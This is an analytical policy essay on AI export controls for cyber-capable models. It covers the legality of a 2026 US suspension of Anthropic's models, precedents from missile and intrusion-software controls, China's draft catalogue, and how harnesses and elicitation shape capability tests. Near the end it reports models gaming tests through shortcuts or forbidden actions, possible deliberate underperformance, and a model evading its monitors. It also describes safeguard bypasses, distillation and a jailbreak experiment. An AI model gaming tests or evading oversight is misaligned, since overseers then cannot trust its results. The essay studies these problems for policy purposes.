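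| Particular answers | Foreign customers whose answers contain controlled technology | Most answers contain none, and nobody knows in advance which will |

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, because they are a file that someone can copy and send. But a control on weights alone would have left foreign customers with remote access to the model while shutting out some of the researchers who could fix its safeguards.

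One argument for treating access as release relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, extract capabilities from its models this way. If customers can rebuild much of a model from its answers, the government could argue that giving them access amounts to handing over the technology.

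*Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the chance of distillation should not make access to a model a release, just as the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code one. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, though this is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule nevertheless leaves object code out.

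The comparison works better for foreigners in the United States than for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export. But a customer abroad who uses Fable does not receive even object code. The distillation argument is also too narrow to support an order as broad as Lutnick's. Distillation takes many queries, which might justify requiring a licence for customers who query in bulk, but hardly for an accountant in Toronto who needs help with one spreadsheet. And the dispute in June was about people using the model to find software flaws, not about rivals copying it.

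The government has a better argument if it treats the answers themselves as technology, a possibility that Rozenshtein raised. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the "development" or "use" of other items they cover, including equipment and software for cyber attacks. If a foreign customer asked for help with such an attack tool and the model supplied a missing piece of its design, that answer might qualify as technology. Release would not be in dispute, because the customer receives the answer.

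But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models, not for any category of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to develop or use. The answers also did not exist yet, so a ban on all access would be a ban on potential access to technology, which BIS had said is not release. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend partly on a technical dispute about how well the safeguards work.

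A control on answers would also be much like a content rule. It would depend on what an answer contains, so the provider would have to sort lawful answers from unlawful ones before sending them to anyone foreign. Anthropic's classifiers already do something similar, and they block some harmless content and miss some harmful content.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR, but the bill was still pending on 30 June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is weak evidence, because only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes write a law simply to remove a doubt.

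The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers sanctions law an even weaker basis for controlling remote use than the route Commerce took. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, but the statute behind them bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### The dispute over the risk

The danger could be real even if the legal case is weak. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the government's side in public and said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".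 According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out an export lawyer's case for stopping exports first and arguing about the technical merits later. This makes sense if the harm cannot be undone. A government can restore access to a model after three weeks, but a foreign intelligence service that has learned of a flaw the model found will still know about it after access is cut off.

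Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

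In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) also argues that the ban did little for security because Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

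Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about Amazon's finding, even though the company had an obvious interest in the result. It is much weaker evidence about the model, because it covered what the researchers got from Fable with most of its safeguards still working, not what someone might get with a better bypass. In the British test, as Cody acknowledges, an earlier version of Mythos had completed the same attack more often than GPT-5.5 did. So other public models could do what the researchers had shown, but probably not everything the government feared.

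The underlying disagreement is over how much weight to give a bypass that nobody has found yet. Before the release, testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually, for every company's models, including its own. If that prospect justifies a ban, it justifies banning every leading model, and Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially halt new releases. Officials could instead require a proven and serious bypass, but they would then need a way to judge seriousness. Anthropic and several other companies have since started to draft a common scale.

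The evidence from the government's own testers is hard to interpret. Kessler told the committee that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials consider unacceptable.

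Some critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic since early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. None of this shows that the security concern was insincere, but a published standard for all developers would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

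Cody also objects more broadly that export controls work on chips, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, but not on files, which anyone can send in seconds. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and then gave up most of those controls, because it could not contain mathematics that people had already published. Sherman (2026) likewise argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones.

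The encryption precedent fits open-weight models better than Fable. Anthropic had not published Fable's weights, and it shut down the model worldwide within hours of the letter, much faster than customs officers could stop a shipment of chips. Commerce easily got access cut off, but the cutoff could not be limited to the people it was meant for, and American companies lost a defensive tool as well.

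### The lawsuit and the November rule

No court ruled on any of these arguments. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. Legion claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

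The threat of another letter therefore remains useful to the government. An executive order of 2 June asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share their most advanced models with officials up to 30 days before release. Asked in July what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that doubts the legal basis for such a letter must still choose between risking penalties by ignoring it and going weeks or months without its newest product by complying.

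The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule in November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that does not settle whether remote access is an export. The rule, in force since 19 November, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the best American chips. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The licence requirement applies mainly to the movement of the chips, which are physical goods, so BIS can restrict remote use without calling it an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

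Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the same rule removed the entry for model weights from the control list. The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025, and BIS never enforced it. Commerce can restrict another model by sending another private letter, but it would risk another lawsuit. Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative, a holding category on the control list for technologies that BIS has not yet classified. To use it, BIS would first have to identify the technical characteristics that make a model dangerous enough to control.

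## Defining an offensive capability in law

A rule that controls AI systems by what they can do needs four parts: a description of a function, such as finding flaws in software; a threshold between a dangerous level of skill and an ordinary one; a test that shows which side of the threshold a system is on; and a duty that follows, such as applying for a licence. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic imposed a duty without a threshold or a test. It named two models, so other developers could not tell from it whether theirs might be next.

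### Range and payload

Governments have had such a rule for missiles since 1987, when the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of these. The founders were worried about nuclear weapons, so they based the thresholds on the rough weight of a simple warhead and about the shortest range that would matter in a regional nuclear conflict.

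An engineer can check a missile against this threshold by calculating its range from its weight, fuel and engine, and other countries can watch test flights by radar and satellite. The regime's technical annex fixes the conditions for the calculation, such as full tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind. A buyer's promise to fly the missile only short distances makes no difference, because the annex disregards operational restrictions. A lighter warhead may not exempt the missile either, because members consider whether it could carry more over a shorter distance.

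Even for missile range, the test conditions can decide the result. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen, and the United States objected that it exceeded the limit. A cruise missile flies further in thin air than near the ground, so its range depends on the flight path. The annex now specifies the most fuel-efficient flight path.

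The regime's categories do not depend on a system's purpose. A rocket that launches satellites could usually deliver a warhead, so large civil launchers are also in the strictest category. So are some large surveillance drones, though their makers never meant them to carry nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat those slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less strict category. The disagreement was over how to control these drones, since nobody disputed that they met the criteria for the strictest category.

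No one has found a measure of the ability to break into networks that is comparable to range for missiles. A missile's range also changes little after the sale, but a model's measured skill can change greatly with a better harness or better elicitation (the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what it can do).

### Intrusion software

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its control lists have no legal force until members write them into national law. By 2013, European companies such as Hacking Team, in Milan, were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. That December, the members added an entry on "intrusion software" to the lists.

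The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software.

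The entry controlled the systems and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company therefore needed a licence to sell a console for controlling infected phones, but a person could carry an infected phone across a border without one. The test was whether a product was "specially designed" for the purpose, with no numerical threshold, and an official could often tell from the product's features and sales brochure.

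Modern operating systems have protective countermeasures that make it hard to run outside instructions, and most serious exploits work by defeating them. The definition of intrusion software therefore covered ordinary exploits as well as spyware. This made the wording on technology a problem, because it could cover an explanation of how to write an exploit.

In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule to put the entry into US law. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS planned to refuse most applications for products that included zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. A researcher who found a flaw in foreign software might need a licence to explain it to the company that could fix it. Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher might also need a licence to discuss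 an exploit with a foreign colleague in the United States. Google warned that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for reporting new flaws, because it found Japan's version of the controls too complicated to comply with.

BIS did not finalise the draft, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry. In Europe, where the entry was already law, it did some of what its designers wanted. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to apply for permission for each sale. The entry worked reasonably well as a control on a company with one kind of product and a few dozen government customers, but badly for a profession whose members exchange exploits every day.

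In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the entry from software that "operates" or "communicates with" intrusion software to software that commands and controls it, and exempted update tools that work with the owner's permission.

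The United States adopted the entry only in October 2021, with a new licence exception that took effect the following March. The exception lets companies send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed countries and most government customers in a longer list of states, including China and Russia. Exports to private customers in China and Russia generally need a licence too, but the rule makes allowances for banks, insurers and hospitals, and for vulnerability disclosure. BIS also made the system owner's consent matter, as it does in criminal law, by withholding the exception if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

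A harness like exploit_agent, which writes and runs exploits, would probably fall under the Wassenaar entry because its makers specially designed it to generate and deliver intrusion software, but the general-purpose model inside it probably would not. The phrase "specially designed" suits products whose makers set out to build a weapon, and a model can become good at attacking without anyone intending it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said the cyber capabilities of its GLM-5.3 model advanced faster than expected in the last stage of training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

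### China's draft of October 2026

China's government had worried about such models for months. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, cites a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss export controls on closed and open models. The ideas included simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

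On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 version, the first part of the catalogue bans exports of the listed technologies under any circumstances, while the second, much longer part restricts exports through a review process set out in other regulations. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

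Two of the AI entries cover functions that matter in an attack. Answering reporters the same day, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) listed "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation" among the proposed bans and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery among the proposed restrictions. Mutation means rewriting malicious code so that security products no longer recognise it. The ministry argued that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it.

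Other entries cover large models and agents in general. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets out the conditions in the draft's annex:

| Technology | Proposed ban | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of any model with 2 trillion parameters, 10^26 FLOP of training compute or a place in the world's top ten |
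| Agents | High-performing agents designed solely or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set levels in planning, teamwork or the use of tools |

For planning, an agent reaches the level if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80 per cent accuracy and complete the subtasks with 90 per cent success. For teamwork, the system must support at least 60 agents working at once, reach 85 per cent consistency and take no more than twice as long as a single agent. For tool use, it must handle at least 200 tools from outside suppliers, choose the right one 90 per cent of the time, and succeed equally often when combining three or more.

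A success rate means little without a set of tasks to measure it on, and Rong mentions none, so these thresholds are less exact than the missile regime's, although they look similar. Any competent agent can complete 20 easy subtasks. The planning threshold is also lower than it looks. If each subtask succeeded 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, an agent would complete a chain of 20 without a failure only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would do much better, but the figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

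The agent thresholds also have little to do with attacks. An agent that plans deliveries for a supermarket could pass all of them, while a small harness that runs one exploit against thousands of servers might pass none.

The top-ten test for models is relative, so a model would drop out of the top ten once enough better ones appeared, even though it could do as much damage as before. By contrast, a missile with a range of 300 km stays on the control list even if newer missiles fly ten times as far. A developer would also have to watch its rivals' releases to know whether it needed a licence. A general ranking does not measure skill at breaking into networks, so officials would have to choose a ranking as well as a cut-off.

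A relative test has the clear advantage of not going out of date. Parameter count is a cruder guide to capability. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but, according to Rong, ranks in the world's top ten. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, which the catalogue also does. CSET sees China's addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. But if the aim is to prevent attacks, the fact that a model has fallen behind newer ones is a poor reason to release it from control.

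The draft also answers a question that divided lawyers in Washington in June, whether remote use of a model counts as an export. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an API, an app or a website does not receive the technology, so the provider needs no licence. Installing the model on servers abroad does count as an export, but the exporter can get an automatic licence if the servers are in its own cloud or the risk is similarly low.

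This exclusion helps Chinese companies that sell AI services abroad, but it also means that the export rules would not apply if a foreign attacker used a restricted model the way the spies used Claude in 2025. The ministry worded the exclusion for restricted models and did not explain whether a company could sell the banned technology, malicious code generation, as an online service.

The draft does not cover technologies already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases of controlled AI technology would get automatic licences. The ministry presents this as support for open development, and it could leave some of the most capable Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, largely uncontrolled.

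Since 16 October, without waiting for the final text, China has required exporters to register with the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or sell control of it to a foreign owner. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and must report the recipient, the purpose and the approximate price.

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and on 22 October EconoTimes reported that the ministries had not issued a final catalogue. The previous full revision suggests that the details may change. The ministry published a draft of that revision in late 2022 and the final version in December 2023. *因时而变*, a law firm's commentary (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024), found that in between, the ministry had narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technologies in response to industry comments.

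### European duties and company thresholds

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This too is a relative standard, though the law also presumes that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute meets it. The developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act does not ban or license offensive capabilities. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

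A code of practice explains the duties, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Its description of cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for newcomers and increasing the damage attackers can do, for instance by automating the work of finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits or carrying out the attack. This description is broader than the Wassenaar entry and closer to how AI-run intrusions work.

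The code does not say how much of this is too much. Each developer has to set its own levels of capability, decide which risks are acceptable and hold back a model that goes beyond them. The law supplies the function and the duty, and the company supplies the threshold and most of the test. Leading developers had already written such thresholds for themselves:

| Developer | Threshold for cyber capability | What follows |
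|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model removes existing limits on scaling up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | The model finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
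| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale | A plan to reduce the risk, and a review before release |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | No formal threshold, but cyber operations were on a list of capabilities to investigate | Further testing |

OpenAI's wording describes an attack much better than a parameter count does, and it would fit a semi-autonomous offensive system fairly well. But reasonable people could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably" well defended, and the company decides. A company in a commercial race has a reason to decide that its new model falls just below the line. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

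Google DeepMind's threshold has a different problem, because it depends on the additional harm a model would cause. Once attackers can get similar help elsewhere, a new model adds less harm, so a developer could argue that the same capability no longer meets the threshold. That may be a fair way to assess one release, but if every company reasons like this, the general level of danger can rise without any of them crossing its own threshold.

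### One skill, two uses

The drafters of all these rules face the same difficulty, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix or exploit it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that, with some exceptions, AI technology is not inherently offensive or defensive, and that what matters is how people develop, deploy and control it. If they are right, no test of a model's skill can show what its users will do.

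ITHome's *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026) reports that Bynario, a Milan start-up that makes defensive software, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 vulnerabilities in the latest version of macOS in three weeks. They included a chain of flaws that could give an attacker complete control of a Mac. Three of Bynario's founders had worked for Hacking Team, the spyware company that the Wassenaar entry was meant to restrain. A test of how well the model Bynario used finds flaws would give the same result whether the company reported them to Apple or sold them to a spy agency.

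Even writing exploits has a defensive use, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit because amateurs with AI tools were flooding it with reports of flaws, many of which did not exist. A law that kept researchers from writing exploits would make it harder for companies like Apple to pick out the reports that mattered.

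The objection is weaker for other parts of an attack. Penetration testers sometimes disguise malicious code or try to stay hidden in a network, but far fewer people need these skills for defence than need to find flaws, and they usually work under a contract with the network's owner. China's draft roughly follows this division. It bans generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts finding vulnerabilities. Exploits fall in between, and it is unclear which entry would cover a tool that finds a flaw and then writes the exploit. The division is also easier to apply to specialised tools than to a general-purpose model, which may well be able to do both.

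Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from access to the same skill. Corsi and colleagues point out that exploiting an existing flaw usually takes less coordination than defending a whole system, though they consider the overall balance unclear. The difference in coordination is a reason to give defenders early access to the most capable models, but a poor one for withholding those models from everyone, since an attacker could still find the flaws with a different model.

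Legislators have tried three ways of separating the uses. One is to exempt particular activities, as the Wassenaar members did in 2017. That exemption solved much of the researchers' problem, because someone who reports a flaw to Apple knows that the report is vulnerability disclosure. It would help a model's developer much less, because the developer supplies a general skill and cannot know in advance which customers will disclose what they find.

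A law can also define an offensive capability by its end use. The US exception does this by excluding exporters who have reason to expect unauthorised use. China's draft ties regulation to end use only in part, though an analyst in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) praises it for doing so. The ban on sensitive agents depends on what the agents are for, but the entries for models depend on their training data, size and rank.

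An end-use test suits a seller who knows its customers. Hacking Team negotiated with each government before a sale and trained that government's staff afterwards, so it could hardly claim ignorance. A hosted model's provider learns about most customers only from what they do later, as Anthropic did in 2025, and by then it has already supplied the capability. An open-weight model's developer may never learn who the users are.

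Governments can also license the user. The US exception has more lenient rules for banks and hospitals than for foreign governments, and the Commerce Department's list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 worked in a similar way. Attackers and defenders use the same skill, and licensing users lets the most capable defenders keep working. But someone has to check who the users are, and attackers can get around that check with stolen API keys.

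Large companies can also get onto such a list more easily than small ones, though small companies find important flaws too. Bynario, for example, has seven employees. An official deciding whether to trust it would have to weigh its defensive product against its founders' years at a spyware company, and testing the model would not help with that decision.

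## Measuring offensive capability: the model or the whole system

A capability-based rule needs a test, but nobody can test a model's hacking skill in isolation. Testers put the model in a harness, set a budget, and record how often the model and harness together succeed. They usually publish the result under the model's name.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, attributes the cyber score to the harness as much as to the model, because the prompt, the tools and the number of steps allowed all change the result. Safeguards also change results, and Anthropic switched them off in July 2026 when it tested how well Claude Opus 5 writes exploits. A score obtained this way describes what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could do.

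If a regulator attributes the harness's contribution to the model, it may restrict a model that adds little to an attack and overlook the harness that makes the attack much more effective.

### Nine planted flaws

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the system. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine security flaws in it, each of a different type, and added some harmless code that looked risky as decoys. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran on an ordinary laptop.

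The full harness worked in two phases. In the first, several copies of the model with different roles searched the source code. Simple text-matching rules flagged suspicious patterns, the model cited particular lines, and another component tidied up the names of the flaw types. In the second phase, the harness fed the program unusual inputs to make it crash, a technique called fuzzing. The researchers had prepared some of these inputs by hand, and the model varied them. A standard memory-error detector then confirmed which crashes came from real flaws.

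The researchers then ran the same model on the same program without the text-matching rules, the hand-made inputs or the tidying of names.

| Set-up | What counted as finding a flaw | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | A finding by any component | 9 of 9 |
| Without the hand-made parts | The model cited the right line | 2 of 9 |
| Without the hand-made parts | An input from the model crashed the program | 0 of 9 |

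The model named the right type of flaw for only one of the two lines. Many of its inputs were useless because they contained placeholder text instead of real values. Even in the full harness it contributed almost nothing. The text-matching rules and hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the harness had already found the single flaw credited to the model's own citation. Reporting "9 of 9" as the model's score would therefore credit it with the work of conventional security tools.

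Riegler and colleagues call this a case study and acknowledge its limits. They used one small program and had improved the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. They tested only one size of model, so they don't know whether a larger one would have succeeded without the harness. An early version of their software also reported a perfect score because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the source code.

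They argue that the gap between nine and zero remains despite these objections, since no amount of work on the harness makes the unaided model find the flaws. They are right about the zero, but the size of the gap also depends on the nine, which the tuning helped to produce. On an unfamiliar program, the full harness might find three flaws or none. The experiment is good evidence that a combined score can mislead, but weak evidence of how much it usually does.

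The harness in this experiment mostly replaced the model. Limiting access to models would hardly affect such a system, because conventional tools could do nearly all of its work. But a harness can also make a capable model more effective, and in that case access to the model matters a great deal.

### Changing the harness and changing the model

Riegler and colleagues report that the same model succeeded between 20 and 80 per cent of the time on a test of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. AgentFlow, a system that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, searches automatically for better harnesses. It spent a week improving a harness around an open-weight model, using 192 graphics processors (about 32,000 processor-hours), and found ten zero-days in a web browser in public use. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which let an attacker escape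 the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well as the leading ones, though the person prompting it had to supply more of the harness.

Changing the model can make an even larger difference. Anthropic had several of its models try to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits, with 250 attempts each. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 131 times and Mythos 5 221 times. This tenfold range and AgentFlow's fourfold range come from different tasks, so they don't show whether models or harnesses matter more in general. But a regulator that ignored either would badly misjudge a system's offensive capability.

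### Official tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack. The first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Cody's essay on the June export ban lists only one completion for GPT-5.5. The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from findings that Anthropic reproduced when it released Opus 5.

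| Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 |

With only ten runs, a result of 3 in 10 could reflect a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so the April figures are too imprecise to rank the two models. The rise to 8 in 10 is harder to explain by chance, and it is consistent with AISI's tests on shorter tasks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

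The simulated network is much easier to attack than most real ones. The model starts inside it, with a set objective, and nobody responds when it triggers an alarm. AISI has since built a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. By July no model had completed the attack on this second network, though Opus 5 had reached step 22 of 23. Only Mythos Preview had completed a third simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack a small company network with weak security once it had a way in.

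OpenAI first classed a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Its experts had the model attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well defended, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Within 12 hours, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the operating system. It took 29 hours to exploit a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. The model ran in OpenAI's standard programming harness, with up to 64 subagents working under a main agent.

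Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the same model on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63 per cent success rate on the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for the previous model. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests had different targets, and perhaps different budgets and harnesses, so both results may be right. Even so, if a law set its threshold at attacks on "hardened targets", the model could meet it in one set of tests and not in the other.

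### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers manage to get out of a model and what somebody else could. Write s(m, h, b) for the success rate of model m in harness h with budget b. A regulator would like to know the highest rate that anyone could reach:

S(m) = the maximum of s(m, h, b) over all harnesses h and budgets b

A developer can try only some harnesses and budgets, so its best result is a lower bound on S(m). Someone with a better harness or more computing power may exceed that result.

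AISI knowingly accepts that some of its tests greatly understate what models can do. For the shorter tasks, it uses a simple harness and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure. In the network simulations, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would do better with more. AISI later found that raising such limits also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

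A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, so it can show that the model has crossed a legal threshold but not that it remains below one. A cruise missile's range is easier to determine because engineers can calculate the best flight path. Nobody knows how to calculate the most effective harness for a model, and someone may build a better one after the model's release.

Test scores can overstate a model's capability, so even the lower bound they give may be wrong. OpenAI suspects that its model's perfect result on one test of exploit-writing was inflated, because the model may have seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and got in that way. Models also cheat. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs.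 If testers miss this, they wrongly count some runs as successes. A model could also underperform deliberately. GPT-6 Astra evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to.

Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their scores as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. They also want independent testers to have enough money and access, and they want more thorough testing before a developer releases a model's weights, since the developer cannot control the model afterwards. They concede that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting access to models, because a developer that cannot tell what others will get a model to do has good reason to be careful about who uses it.

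### When safeguard scores overstate harm

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In their other experiment, Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts to jailbreak each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The requests concerned explosives, phishing and breaking into a computer. Another language model judged whether each attempt had worked. One of the researchers then read every answer judged successful and counted only those with specific, usable instructions for causing harm.

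| Share of the 225 attempts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the automated judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful instructions, according to the researcher | 45.8% | 0% |

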